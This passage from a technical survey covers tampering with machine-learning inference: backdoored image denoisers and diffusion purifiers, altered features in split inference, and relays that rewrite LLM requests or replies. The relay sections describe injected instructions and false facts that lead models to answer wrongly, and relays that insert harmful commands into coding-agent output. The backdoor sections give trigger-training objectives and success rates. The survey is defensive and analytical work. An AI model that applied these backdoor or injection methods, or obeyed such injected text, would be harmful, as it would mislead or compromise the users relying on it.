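The malicious decoder tries to mislead the classifier on every image, so a user who ran a few labelled pictures through the system would quickly notice. Later attacks avoid this with a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *I2I Backdoor*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind GlitchHiker, put a backdoor into networks that remove noise from images. They assume the attacker publishes a trained denoiser for others to download and does not know which classifier will use its output.

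The attack uses two universal perturbations. The trigger, t, changes each pixel value of the noisy image by no more than 15 brightness levels. The other pattern, u, is one that misleads classifiers. If x is a noisy picture and y is the same picture without noise, the denoiser F learns to minimise

‖F(x) − y‖₂ + ‖F(x + t) − (y + u)‖₂.

An ordinary picture therefore comes out clean. A picture with the trigger also comes out clean, except that the denoiser has added u.

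The researchers computed u against one ImageNet classifier and tested it on three others, with five denoiser designs. Between 72.5% and 85.9% of attacks succeeded. On pictures without the trigger, the backdoored denoiser lowered the classifiers' accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points compared with a clean one, so a routine accuracy test would probably not reveal the backdoor. The paper does not give a success rate for triggered pictures that pass through a clean denoiser, so it is unclear how many errors the trigger causes by itself.

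Adversarial training of the classifiers reduced the success rate to between 35.9% and 46.2%, but also lowered ordinary accuracy by about 2.8%. In a related test, where the trigger made the denoiser output an unrelated image, the backdoor still worked after 50 rounds of retraining the denoiser on clean pictures.

An intermediary who can add t to an image could instead add u directly, without a backdoor. But a clean denoiser might remove u, and a detector placed before the denoiser might recognise it. With the backdoor, u appears only after the image has passed both.

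*BadSR* (2025) reports a similar effect with super-resolution, in which a network turns a small picture into a more detailed one. Pictures from its backdoored network misled three CIFAR10 classifiers and several object detectors.

### Purifiers that preserve the attack

Diffusion models can also serve as a defence. In adversarial purification, a system adds random noise to each incoming image and has the model remove it, in the hope that any adversarial perturbation will disappear along with the noise. *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker can put a backdoor in the purifier.

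Their trigger is a pattern r that the attacker blends faintly into the image:

x_r = (1 − α)x + αr.

The attacker first optimises a perturbation r to mislead a shadow classifier, then trains the purifier to rebuild both ordinary images and images that contain r. The purifier still removes other perturbations but keeps r as part of the image.

On CIFAR10, a clean purifier reduced the success rate of triggered images to 11.6% for causing any wrong label and 10.4% for causing a chosen one. With the backdoored purifier, the rates were 81.7% and 78.4%. The paper gives the same two figures elsewhere for a trigger optimised against three shadow classifiers. With only one shadow classifier, the rates were 78.6% and 67.5%. Accuracy fell from 89.2% to 89.0% on ordinary images and from 86.3% to 84.5% on images altered with PGD, so someone who tested the purifier against standard attacks would conclude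 that it worked.

How well the attack transferred depended on the type of classifier. Against a vision transformer, whose internal structure is very different from the shadow models', the chosen label appeared only 10.4% of the time, about chance for ten classes. Adding a transformer to the shadow models raised this to 36.5%. The attack also worked on ImageNet pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, producing the chosen label 70.2% of the time against one classifier and 41.6% against a transformer. These pictures are much closer in size to real camera images than those in the VAE experiments.

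Li and colleagues also tested a version where the trigger is a harmless 5-by-5-pixel patch and the purifier itself creates the adversarial pattern. This is closer to the malicious decoder, because a normal-looking patch goes in and an adversarial example comes out. It caused a wrong label in 87.3% of cases, but accuracy on ordinary images fell from 89.2% to 80.6%, and training often failed. The researchers think it is harder for the purifier to learn to output something different from its input than to leave a pattern alone.

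The backdoor also undermines certified robustness. Some systems use a diffusion model to remove the noise from the noisy copies that randomised smoothing creates. On CIFAR10, such a system correctly labelled 59.8% of triggered images with a guarantee at radius 0.5 when it used the clean model, but only 8.7% when it used the backdoored one.

The researchers tried several defences:

- **Limiting the purifier's changes.** They forced each output to stay within 8 brightness levels of the input. The attack still succeeded 85.6% of the time, and accuracy against ordinary adversarial examples fell to 33.4%.
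- **Adversarial training of the classifier.** Success for a chosen label fell to between 8.0% and 11.9%. When the attacker prepared a stronger trigger against a similarly trained shadow model, it rose again to between 20.2% and 37.1%.
- **Looking for a bias in the outputs.** They added so much noise to clean images that the purifier had to invent most of each picture, then counted the labels. A backdoored purifier tends to invent pictures that contain the trigger, so the labels cluster in one class. This separated 10 clean models from 10 backdoored ones fairly well when the attack had a chosen label, but less clearly when it did not.

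An attacker may not need to supply the purifier. In another test, the victim fine-tuned a clean model on data in which the attacker had altered 1% of the images, and the resulting backdoor worked 74.9% of the time.

### Learned image codecs

A learned codec replaces a format such as JPEG with a trained encoder and decoder, so it closely resembles the system that Wang and colleagues describe. However, two later backdoor attacks on these codecs changed the encoder. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Image Compression via Adaptive Frequency Trigger* (2023) left the decoder untouched and still targeted downstream face recognition and image segmentation. *Robust and Transferable Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Image Compression* (2024) explains the choice: the decoder and the compressed data are usually secured, but a victim may download an encoder from an untrusted source.

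Whether the encoder or the decoder is easier to replace depends on the system. The decoder is more exposed if a camera maker fixes the encoder in the camera's firmware and the operator downloads the decoder as ordinary software. If the sender chooses the encoder, the encoder may be easier to replace. Verifying only the decoder would miss both of these attacks.

An attacker who cannot replace either half may still benefit from the compression. In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) found that perturbing the compressed form of an image was much more effective than perturbing its pixels with the same nominal budget. They argue that compression discards information, which moves images closer to the boundaries between classes. The budgets were only nominally equal, however, and a small change to compressed data may become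 a larger one in the decoded picture.

By contrast, *NIC-RobustBench* (2025) found that adversarial attacks on learned codecs had no noticeable effect on image classification or depth estimation, although they clearly harmed object detection. Those attacks targeted the codecs and not the classifier, so the results show that a badly rebuilt picture is often still recognisable, but not that a classifier would withstand a decoder trained specifically to mislead it.

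A system also cannot rely on an untampered codec to remove adversarial perturbations. *Transferable Learned Image Compression-Resistant Adversarial Perturbations* (2024) describes perturbations designed to survive compression, and reports that they also work with codecs other than the one used to create them.

### Decoders in semantic communication

Semantic communication, a research approach to wireless networks, extends the idea of a learned codec. The transmitter extracts and sends only the features that matter for the task, and the receiver's decoder turns them into a picture or a label. This saves bandwidth, but the receiver has no original to check the result against.

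*Toward Polymorphic Backdoor against Semantic Communication via Intensity-Based Poisoning* (2026) points out that a classification backdoor only has to push an output across a class boundary. A backdoor in a semantic decoder has the harder task of controlling a whole reconstructed image, surviving radio noise and compression, and leaving normal images intact.

New kinds of trigger are also possible with radio. In *A Channel-Triggered Backdoor Attack on Wireless Semantic Image Reconstruction* (2025), the decoder outputs the attacker's chosen image when the channel noise reaches a set power. The decoder can learn this because its training already includes the effects of the channel. But noise also varies naturally, so the backdoor might activate when the attacker doesn't intend it to.

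*Wireless Backdoor Attack and Defense for Semantic Communications over Multiple Access Channel* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by a transmitted waveform. Two transmitters share one receiver, which has a separate decoder for each. The waveform reaches both decoders, but only one has the backdoor. That decoder outputs the attacker's chosen label, while the other keeps working almost normally. The attack success rate stayed high over a broad range of trigger strengths.

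*Detecting Backdoor Attacks via Similarity in Semantic Communication Systems* (2025) proposes a backdoor detector that measures similarity. Inspecting the source images would not reveal a trigger in the radio channel, because the attacker does not alter them.

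## Altered features between the two halves of a split model

A learned codec sends a compressed picture, which the receiver rebuilds before classifying it. In split inference, also called collaborative inference, the receiver never gets a picture. A small device such as a camera runs the first layers of the classifier and sends their output to a server, which runs the rest. If M₁ is the device's part of the network and M₂ is the server's, then

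h = M₁(x) and label = M₂(h),

where h is a long list of numbers called intermediate features. The layer after which the network divides is the cut point. Some systems move it while running, to suit the network and the device's workload, so the device also tells the server which cut it used.

Features can take up a lot of bandwidth. When VGG19, a widely used image classifier, is split at a deep layer, the features are 14 × 14 × 512, or 100,352 numbers. Splitting it at one earlier layer produces four times as many. MPEG, the group behind many common video formats, is developing a standard for compressing features, ISO's *Feature coding for machines*, and has issued a committee draft.

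An intermediary between the two halves of the model alters the data after the first half has processed it. People do not normally look at these features, so the altered ones only have to pass whatever automatic checks the server runs.

### Blending the features of two images

Yousefi, Mounesan and Debroy (2025), in *AdVAR-DNN*, introduced an attack on this link. Yousefi and Debroy (2026), in *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference*, then used the attack to test a detector. Their attacker can read and change the features but does not know the model, the cut point or the original picture. The attack has four steps:

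1. Record features as they pass.
2. Group the recordings by model and cut point, and train a VAE on each group.
3. When new features arrive, encode them to a latent code z_o, and choose a target code z_t from the codes the VAE has learned.
4. Blend the two codes, decode the result, and send it to the server in place of the genuine features.

The blending formula is

z = (1 − v)z_o + v z_t,

where v is the strength of the attack, from 0 to 1. Suppose that each code had only two numbers, with z_o = (1, −0.5) and z_t = (−1, 1).

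| Strength v | Blended code z | Distance from z_o |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.5) | 0 |
| 0.2 | (0.6, −0.2) | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | (−0.2, 0.4) | 1.5 |
| 1 | (−1, 1) | 2.5 |

If the server gave one label when the first number was positive and another when it was negative, the label would change once v passed 0.5. The real codes were longer (32 numbers at one VGG19 cut), and the boundaries between classes were more complicated.

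Wang and colleagues' malicious decoder needed gradients from the victim model or a shadow model. This VAE needs neither because it learns only to rebuild the features it receives, but it gives the attacker little control over which wrong label results. Yousefi and colleagues measured how well features fall into separate groups, on a scale where 1 means clearly separate and 0 means overlapping. Features grouped by model (VGG19 or MobileNet) scored 0.881, while features grouped by class scored only about 0.25. An attacker can therefore tell which model produced a recording more easily than what the recording shows.

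An attacker could solve this problem by turning the features back into pictures. *What Your Features Reveal* (2025) describes a method that learns to do this from fewer than 4,096 pairs of images and features. But to collect those pairs, the attacker would have to run known images through the device's half of the model, which someone who only listens on the link cannot do.

### Success by cut point

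Yousefi and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes. The table gives each classifier's accuracy on untouched features, features that the attacker's VAE rebuilt without blending (v = 0), and features altered at full strength (v = 1).

| Classifier | Cut after layer | Untouched | v = 0 | v = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 3 | 77.97% | 13% | 3% |
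| AlexNet | 6 | 77.97% | 44% | 1% |
| AlexNet | 8 | 77.97% | 36% | 0% |
| AlexNet | 10 | 77.97% | 41% | 0% |
| VGG19 | 12 | 82.2% | 19% | 1% |
| VGG19 | 16 | 82.2% | 50.06% | 42.45% |
| VGG19 | 18 | 82.2% | 67% | 0% |
| VGG19 | 20 | 82.2% | 78% | 0% |
| MobileNet | 20 | 69.4% | 2% | 1% |
| MobileNet | 40 | 69.4% | 4% | 0% |
| MobileNet | 50 | 69.4% | 15.5% | 0% |
| MobileNet | 63 | 69.4% | 7.84% | 1% |

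At most cuts, the VAE caused much of the accuracy loss before any blending. MobileNet's accuracy fell to between 2% and 15.5% at v = 0, which left little for blending to reduce. The 2026 paper counts this loss as attack success and lists a 97.12% success rate for MobileNet at layer 20 with v = 0. MobileNet's predictions on the altered features also had low confidence, which a server could treat as a warning.

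The attack worked as intended at VGG19's deepest cut, where the VAE alone lowered accuracy by about four percentage points and blending then reduced it to zero. At full strength, the classifier's average confidence in its answers was 0.9879. The attack already succeeded almost every time at v = 0.6, both at this cut and at layer 18.

When v = 1, the original code drops out of the formula, and the server receives plausible features unrelated to the current picture. With 100 classes, almost any other picture would produce a wrong label. An intermediary could therefore get much the same result by replaying recorded features, without training a VAE. The VAE is useful mainly for partial blends and for making features that do not exactly repeat an earlier recording. The 42.45% accuracy for VGG19 at layer 16 is puzzling. Because the output at v = 1 no longer depends on the picture, accuracy should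 have dropped to about 1%, unless the targets often belonged to the same class as the originals. The paper does not explain the result.

The attacker would not need to record data for long. Yousefi and colleagues used 50,000 recordings in their main tests, but at VGG19's deepest cut, using more than 2,000 did little to raise the classifier's confidence in its wrong answers. A camera sending 10 frames a second would supply 2,000 recordings in under three and a half minutes, although consecutive frames look alike and would be less useful for training the VAE than varied photographs.

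According to *How Breakable Is Privacy* (2025), deeper layers produce features that are harder to turn back into pictures, which favours a deep cut for privacy, but Yousefi and colleagues found that deeper cuts were more vulnerable to their attack. A shallow cut is not much of a defence either, since an intermediary could still replay genuine features there.

### Two signs of a blended code

Yousefi and Debroy's detector runs on the server's side and also uses a VAE. They train it on features received during an initial period that they assume is free of attacks. For each new set of features h, the encoder produces a code z and the decoder produces a rebuilt version h_r. The detector then computes two scores:

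reconstruction error = ‖h − h_r‖₂²

latent shift = ‖z − z_ref‖₂

Here z_ref is the code that the VAE has learned for ordinary features. The paper uses the symbol z_t for both this reference and the attacker's target, and does not make clear how the detector calculates the reference. Altered features should score higher on both measures because they lie further from the VAE's training data.

The baseline version raises an alarm when the two scores are too far from their normal range. On a clean link, it had an accuracy of 0.969, flagging 0.4% of genuine features and missing 5.5% of altered ones.

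Yousefi and Debroy then added impulsive noise, which leaves most values nearly unchanged and changes a few by a large amount. Accuracy fell to 0.835, and the share of genuine features that the detector flagged rose to 30.1%. It missed 4.2% of attacks, slightly fewer than before, so the noise mostly made genuine features look altered. At 10 frames a second, the baseline detector would go from raising one false alarm every 25 seconds to raising three every second.

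The classifier tolerated noise much better than the detector did. In the "severe" setting, 30% of transmissions were noisy and each value in them had a 10% chance of corruption, but VGG19 lost 0.57 percentage points of accuracy. In the "extreme" setting it lost 8.29 points. Noise could therefore make an operator's detector useless while the classifier still works well.

### Allowing for noise

Reconstruction error is sensitive to impulsive noise because it squares the differences before adding them. If five rebuilt values differ from the received ones by 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, the reconstruction error is 0.27. If noise changes the last difference to 9, the error rises to 81.18, but the median difference is still 0.2.

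The noise-aware detector adds two measures that resist such jumps. One is the median difference. The other is the median absolute deviation, which shows how widely the differences typically spread around that median:

MAD = median(|Rᵢ − median(R)|),

where Rᵢ is the difference at position i. In the example, it is 0.1 both before and after the noise. An attacker's decoder regenerates every value, so it is more likely to shift the medians than noise that affects only a few. A one-class classifier, trained only on genuine features, combines the four measures and raises an alarm when they fall outside the normal range.

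Yousefi and Debroy report the results as AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. For VGG19 at layer 20 with moderate noise, the noise-aware detector scored between 0.815 and 0.857, depending on the attack's strength, and a version without the noise measures scored between 0.348 and 0.730. The next table gives the noise-aware scores at v = 0.8.

| Classifier and cut | Moderate noise | Severe noise | Extreme noise |
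|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, layers 12 to 18 | – | 0.994–1.000 | – |
| VGG19, layer 20 | 0.815 | 0.555 | 0.465 |
| AlexNet, layer 3 | 0.916 | 0.953 | 0.705 |
| AlexNet, layer 6 | 0.733 | 0.768 | 0.528 |
| AlexNet, layer 8 | 0.808 | 0.918 | 0.625 |
| AlexNet, layer 10 | 0.770 | 0.567 | 0.527 |
| MobileNet, layer 20 | 0.838 | 0.819 | 0.619 |
| MobileNet, layer 40 | 0.830 | 0.981 | 0.943 |
| MobileNet, layer 50 | 0.945 | 0.926 | 0.914 |

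The paper's abstract reports "up to 90% AUROC", but the individual scores range from perfect to slightly worse than guessing. Extreme noise brought the detector close to chance for VGG19 at layer 20 and for most AlexNet cuts, but not for MobileNet at layers 40 and 50. Several scores were higher with severe noise than with moderate noise. Extra noise should not help a detector, so small differences in this table probably mean little.

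The sharp drop for VGG19 between layers 18 and 20 is more informative because layer 20 is also where the attacker's VAE rebuilt features most faithfully. This suggests that the detector mainly finds the VAE's reconstruction errors. If so, it does worst where the attack is most convincing. It should also miss replayed features, which are genuine and contain no such errors. Yousefi and Debroy did not test replay. They also assumed that the attacker knows nothing about the detector, so nobody has shown how it would perform against a decoder trained to keep the detector's scores low.

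Checking one set of features took about 13 milliseconds at most of the VGG19 and MobileNet cuts, on a server with a workstation graphics card. It took about 47 milliseconds at the two cuts with the largest grids, which is too long for one processor to keep up with 30 frames a second.

### Would a MAC make the detector unnecessary?

Yousefi and Debroy rule out some stronger protections. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data it cannot read, and secure multiparty computation lets several parties compute a result without showing each other their inputs. They say both would overburden a small device, and that differential privacy, which adds random noise to hide details, would make the classifier less accurate.

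All three mainly keep data secret, whereas this attack changes the data. The obvious remedy is a message authentication code, which neither paper considers. The 2025 paper explicitly assumes that both the device and the server are trustworthy, so the two could share a secret key, and the server could reject any features without a valid tag, however natural they looked.

The extra computation is a weak objection to adding a tag. Layer 20 is the last of VGG19's 16 convolutional layers, so a device that sends features from there has already done billions of multiplications for each image. At four bytes per number, the tag would have to cover about 400 kilobytes, which takes little work by comparison.

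The tag should also cover a frame number, to prevent replay, and the cut point. VGG19's features have the same dimensions at layers 16, 18 and 20, so if an intermediary changed only the stated cut point, the server might feed the features into the wrong layer without an error. If the system uses lossy compression, the device should compute the tag after compressing the features, because the server never receives the exact originals.

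Noise is a better reason to want a detector, but only on links that can deliver data with errors. A MAC fails if a single bit changes. Ordinary digital networks correct errors caused by radio noise or resend damaged packets, so the server normally receives exactly what the device sent. Camera noise does not affect verification because it enters before the device computes the tag.

*Can Knowledge Improve Security?* (2025) describes semantic communication systems in which neural networks turn extracted features directly into radio symbols, without the usual aim of delivering every bit correctly. Quality then declines gradually as the channel gets worse (*Intelligent Wiretap Code Design*, 2026). The received features are always slightly wrong, so an ordinary MAC would reject nearly all of them. Yousefi and Debroy's noise model fits such a link much better than it fits Wi-Fi or Ethernet, and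 their detector is best justified there.

### When the device itself is compromised

A MAC does not protect the features from malware on the device. The malware can alter the features before the device computes the tag, or use the key to tag features of its own, and the server will accept them.

Such an attacker may also know far more than the one in these experiments. Yousefi and colleagues point out that a system with a movable cut point has to store the whole model on the device. Malware there could read all the parameters and use gradients to calculate a perturbation, so the detector's scores against blended codes are weak evidence of how it would do against this attacker. Dividing the model among several devices would limit how much of it each one holds. Patel, Hasan and Rahman (2024) investigated in *Detection and Mitigation of Subtle Feature-map Attacks* whether a malicious device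 holding only part of the network could still pose a threat.

The server could instead require evidence of how the device produced its features. Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026), in *VECODI*, built a system for microcontrollers in which a small protected part of the chip supervises the classifier. The protected part issues a proof that the expected code read its input from the real sensor interface and ran to completion on the intended model. The system added 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07%, to the running time. They designed it for models that run entirely on the device, but the same kind of proof could in principle cover M₁, with h as its output. The proof is reliable only if the protected code has no flaws and nobody tampers with the hardware. A device between the camera and the microcontroller could still supply a false picture, and the proof would be valid.

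## Relays that change requests to hosted models

Many organisations send each picture or text over the internet to a company that hosts the model and returns a label or an answer. The customer does not control the server, unlike in split inference, where one operator usually controls both the device and the server and can give them a shared secret key. The data may also pass through a third company on the way.

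### A picture altered before encryption

Wang and colleagues use Google's Cloud Vision service as their example. A program on the customer's machine sends pictures to Google over HTTPS (encrypted web traffic), and Google's servers list the objects, faces or logos they find. Because an attacker on the network cannot read these messages or change them undetected, the researchers place the attacker on the customer's machine. A tampered copy of the program, or malware that loads its own code into the genuine one, redirects each picture to a generative model on the same machine. The model turns the picture into an adversarial example, which the program encrypts and sends to Google.

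The program encrypts the picture and computes the integrity check after the picture has been altered. HTTPS then works as designed, and even with a stronger cipher, the server would decrypt the altered picture and the integrity check would succeed.

The attacker does not have to break into a router, decrypt anything or look at the pictures, and the attack continues until someone removes the software. However, the researchers presented this only as a case study. They did not test it on Google's service or any other, and they left real applications for future work. They also would not know the parameters of Google's classifier, and their decoder was much less reliable without that knowledge.

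Their argument that network monitoring would expose invented replies is also incomplete, because malware could send the genuine picture, wait for the genuine reply and change the label after decryption. The traffic would then look normal. Altering the picture still helps the attacker in one way, because the provider's own records will show its model giving the wrong label.

### Why encryption stops at a relay

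A relay, also called a router or gateway, is a service that forwards customers' requests to model providers. Relays are common for large language models (LLMs), which generate text in response to written requests. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026; not the team that built the USB camera device) lists three reasons for using relays: lower prices, convenient payment and access to models unavailable in the customer's region. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that one large relay, OpenRouter, offers more than 400 models from over 60 providers.

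HTTPS uses TLS, which protects a connection between two endpoints. With a relay there are two connections:

1. The customer's program opens a TLS session with the relay and sends the request q.
2. The relay decrypts q. It can forward q unchanged or replace it with an altered request q′ = χ(q).
3. The relay opens a second TLS session with the provider and sends q′.
4. The provider's model M returns the answer M(q′), which the relay decrypts, possibly changes, and encrypts again for the customer.

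The relay has the plain text of both the request and the answer, although someone listening on either connection cannot read them. An attacker who controls the relay therefore does not have to break any encryption. The customer's program correctly accepts the relay's certificate as valid, because it was set up to contact the relay.

Some changes are part of the relay's service. As Wu and colleagues note, a relay may convert a request into another provider's format, return a stored answer or switch to a backup model that the customer has accepted. If one relay forwards requests to another, each can read and change them, and a customer who notices a fault may not be able to tell which relay caused it. One proposed remedy is to run the relay in attested hardware, which would limit what its operator could do.

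An honest operator can also run compromised software. LiteLLM is an open-source program for building relays, and its packaged version has more than 240 million downloads on one site. Fu and colleagues report that two malicious releases of LiteLLM in March 2026 stole passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

### Questions rewritten on the way

*Injecting Falsehoods* (Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2025) measures what happens when an intermediary rewrites factual questions before they reach an LLM. An attack succeeds if the model answers the original question correctly but the rewritten one incorrectly.

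In one example, a user asks who won a Nobel Prize for discovering that genes can change position on chromosomes. The correct answer is Barbara McClintock. The intermediary can add an instruction to give a wrong answer, begin the request with the false statement that Marie Curie won the prize, or begin it with an unrelated statement taken at random from another question.

The researchers took 3,000 questions from three public collections and tested each model only on those it could answer without interference. They asked each question ten times, took the most common answer and gave the models no access to outside information. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over the three collections.

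| Model | Instruction to answer wrongly | False fact | Unrelated fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42% | 17% | 17% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85% | 30% | 18% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 53% | 24% | 34% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 36% | 44% | 25% |
| Mistral-7B | 45% | 50% | 22% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 76% | 65% | 39% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| Average | 55% | 43% | 26% |

The crudest method, asking the model for a wrong answer, worked best on average. Fastowski and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini did so badly against it because the model follows instructions well. In a sense the model makes no mistake, since it was asked for a wrong answer and gave one, much as an image classifier is correct when it labels a stop sign that an intermediary has inserted. Training models to refuse such requests would be awkward because people sometimes want wrong answers, for example when they write a multiple-choice quiz.

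All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, so these percentages are a poor guide to current ones. GPT-4o resisted false facts much better than the smallest models did, and newer models may do better still. It is less clear that they would resist an added instruction, because they cannot distinguish the customer's sentences from added ones.

Companies also use LLMs to sort messages or screen posts, and each request contains both the item and the instructions for labelling it. Suppose a clinic asks a model to mark patients' messages as "urgent" or "routine". A relay could leave every message intact and add an instruction that chest pain counts as routine. A relay in front of an ordinary image classifier cannot redefine the labels this way, because the classes are fixed in the model. Fastowski and colleagues tested recall of facts, not classification, and their success rates for open questions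 may not carry over to a choice between two labels.

### Uncertainty as a warning

The same researchers tried to detect rewritten questions from how unsure the model was of its answer. An LLM writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each. One measure of uncertainty is perplexity. For an answer of T tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_T, it is

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) / T).

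GPT-4o's average perplexity on one collection was 1.05 for untouched questions and 1.55 when the intermediary added the instruction to answer wrongly. Perplexity is about 1.05 if every token has a probability of 0.95, and about 1.54 if every token has a probability of 0.65.

The detector is a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. It uses perplexity and two related measures, and the researchers trained separate versions for each LLM. The average AUROC scores were 0.948 for the added instruction, 0.867 for false facts and 0.89 for unrelated facts. The paper's headline figure of 94.8% applies only to detectors trained for the first attack. A real customer would not know which attack to expect, and detectors trained on all three attacks together did worse.

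False facts are harder to detect because a plausible false statement gives the model an answer to copy, which can make it more confident. They were the most effective attack against Phi-3.5-mini, yet on one collection they lowered its perplexity from 1.21 to 1.14.

A customer who runs this detector normally receives the token probabilities through the relay. A relay that rewrote the question could also replace those probabilities with the values of a confident answer. The detector would be more reliable on the provider's side, where the relay cannot alter the probabilities. Fastowski and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might also choose rewrites that keep uncertainty low.

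### Changing the answer instead

A relay could change the reply instead of the request. If the reply is a single label, this works every time, whereas the best rewriting method in the table succeeded in 55% of cases on average. Fastowski and colleagues say they focus on requests because some companies check signatures on replies but leave requests unsigned. A relay that rewrites the request then gets a genuine, signed answer to a question the customer never asked. To prevent this, the provider's signature would have to cover both the request and the answer.

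Fu and colleagues studied altered replies to coding agents, which are programs that let an LLM edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. In their tests, the provider's model returns a normal reply, and the relay alters it to include a harmful command. The methods range from crudely replacing the whole reply to generating a new one that blends the command into the model's normal style. They tested Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode with 400 prepared attacks, and without extra protection the agents had a defence success rate of 0%. Lists of permitted commands and review by another LLM helped only partly.

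These results show how much damage a relay can do, but they provide no evidence about misclassified inputs, because the model received the right request and answered it properly.

### What researchers have found in real relays

The largest count comes from *Your Agent Is Mine* by Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), who bought access to 28 paid relays through online marketplaces and shops and collected 400 free ones from public communities. One paid relay and eight free ones, 2.1% of the total, inserted malicious code into traffic. Two relays used triggers to evade detection. Seventeen relays accessed login credentials for Amazon's cloud service that the researchers had planted, and one relay took cryptocurrency from a wallet the researchers owned.

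This is good evidence that some operators tamper with code and steal credentials, but it does not show how many relays alter a customer's question or an item a model is supposed to classify.

Wu and colleagues tested 20 relays in October 2026, half of them cheaper than the official services. They sent harmless requests for code and setup instructions to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, and confirmed no malicious insertions in 3,332 replies. The two results are compatible, because if 2.1% of all relays inserted code, a random sample of 20 would include no such relay about two times in three. However, the samples were not random and came from different markets. The requests also contained no credentials or long histories, which might have triggered an attack.

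Token counts were the closest thing to evidence that relays altered requests. Providers charge by the token, so they report how many each request contained. For one question, the official service reported 36 input tokens, while two relays reported 4,416 and a third reported 4,418. Five relays reported between about 4,200 and 60,000 more tokens than the official service for identical requests. A relay could produce this surplus by adding a long set of hidden instructions to every request or by reporting false numbers. At one relay, the researchers confirmed from the account balance that customers paid for the extra tokens, but this did not show whether the extra text existed.

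Wu and colleagues also compared the relays' answers with official ones, asking 25 factual and reasoning questions per model, five times each. In the first round, they flagged nine of the 20 relays because their answers differed enough from the official ones. One relay's version of Claude Opus 5 answered 40.9% correctly, compared with 100% for the official version. Six relays, including all five with the large token surpluses, were still flagged when the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later.

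The relay may have substituted a cheaper model without changing the request. Added instructions could also lower accuracy. In an early pilot, the official Claude Opus 5 got 6 out of 40 questions right when the researchers told the models to refuse questions they could not answer, and 20 right after they removed that instruction. The pilot did not isolate the cause, but it suggests that a single sentence in a request can greatly affect accuracy.

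Four relays returned tool calls, which are requests for the customer's software to run a function, even though the customer's request had disabled them. One relay returned 24 of the 30 calls. It may have dropped the setting before forwarding the request, but the researchers could not rule out that the reply was changed or that the model ignored the setting. The official services returned no such calls, and neither did any relay in the second round.

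A customer who uses a hosted model as a classifier could run a similar comparison by sending items with known labels both directly and through the relay. This would catch a relay that makes many labels wrong, but it is much less likely to catch occasional tampering. In a simulation, Wu and colleagues replaced about a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers with those of GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, and their test flagged the mixture only 4% of the time. A relay that altered only a few chosen items would be even harder to detect, especially if it recognised the test items and left them alone.

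## Authenticating data from the sensor to the model

A relay that rewrites requests, a forged stop sign and an edited scan all succeed because the receiver cannot verify where its data came from. A cryptographic tag lets the receiver check this. The defender does not have to predict what tampered data will look like, because changing even one pixel invalidates the tag.

### How a tag stops alteration and replay

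With a message authentication code (MAC), the sender and receiver share a secret key k, and each keeps a counter. For a packet or frame m, the sender computes

tag = MAC(k, id ‖ m ‖ n),

where id identifies the data stream, n is the counter, and ‖ joins the pieces end to end.

AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers, has standardised this method for messages between a car's computers. The scheme, SecOC, works as follows according to AUTOSAR's *Specification of Secure Onboard Communication Protocol* (2024):

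1. The sender computes the tag from the identifier, the message and the full counter.
2. It sends the message, the tag and usually the last few bits of the counter, then increases the counter.
3. The receiver works out the full counter from those bits and its own records.
4. It computes the tag for itself and compares the result with the tag that arrived. If they differ, it can retry with the next possible counter value. After a set number of failures, it discards the message.

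An intermediary who alters the message m would need a new tag but could not compute one without the key k. The identifier prevents the intermediary from passing off a rear camera's frame as the front camera's.

The counter prevents replay. Suppose the sender transmits only the last eight bits of the counter, so 1,000 goes out as 232. A receiver that last accepted 999 takes 232 to mean 1,000, and the tag matches. If an intermediary replays the message after the receiver has reached 1,005, the receiver takes 232 to mean 1,256, the next number that ends in the same bits. The tag it computes for 1,256 does not match the one in the message.

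With short counters, a receiver can get a message's number wrong after an interruption. If it misses messages 1,000 to 1,299, message 1,300 arrives marked 20, which the receiver interprets as 1,044. Retrying with 1,300 fixes the error, but a longer gap needs more retries or a separate way to resynchronise. *Extending AUTOSAR's Counter-based Solution for Freshness of Authenticated Messages in Vehicles* proposes a faster way to resynchronise.

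A counter does not reveal a steady delay. If an intermediary holds every frame for two seconds and forwards them in order, the counter values are still correct. A timestamp covered by the tag would expose the delay if the two clocks agree. However, the receiver has to allow for small clock errors, so it must remember recent timestamps to prevent anyone from replaying a frame within that margin.

A digital signature replaces the shared key with a pair of keys. The sender signs with a private key, and receivers check the signature with the public key. A receiver who can check a MAC can also forge one, but the public key doesn't let receivers forge a signature. Signatures therefore suit photographs and scans that many people need to verify. According to AUTOSAR's specification, a sender can transmit only part of a MAC, but a receiver needs the whole signature.

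### What a tag costs

In Peri and Wool's test car, each frame of about 2.35 million bytes travels in 263 packets. A 16-byte tag on every packet would add 4,208 bytes, or about 0.18%.

Signatures take more space and time. Ed25519, a common type, produces 64-byte signatures, which would add 0.71%. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that creating one took 57 microseconds. Signing all 263 packets at that speed would take 15 of the 50 milliseconds available at 20 frames a second, and an image sensor would probably be slower than the computer used in that test. Signing once per frame would save most of this time.

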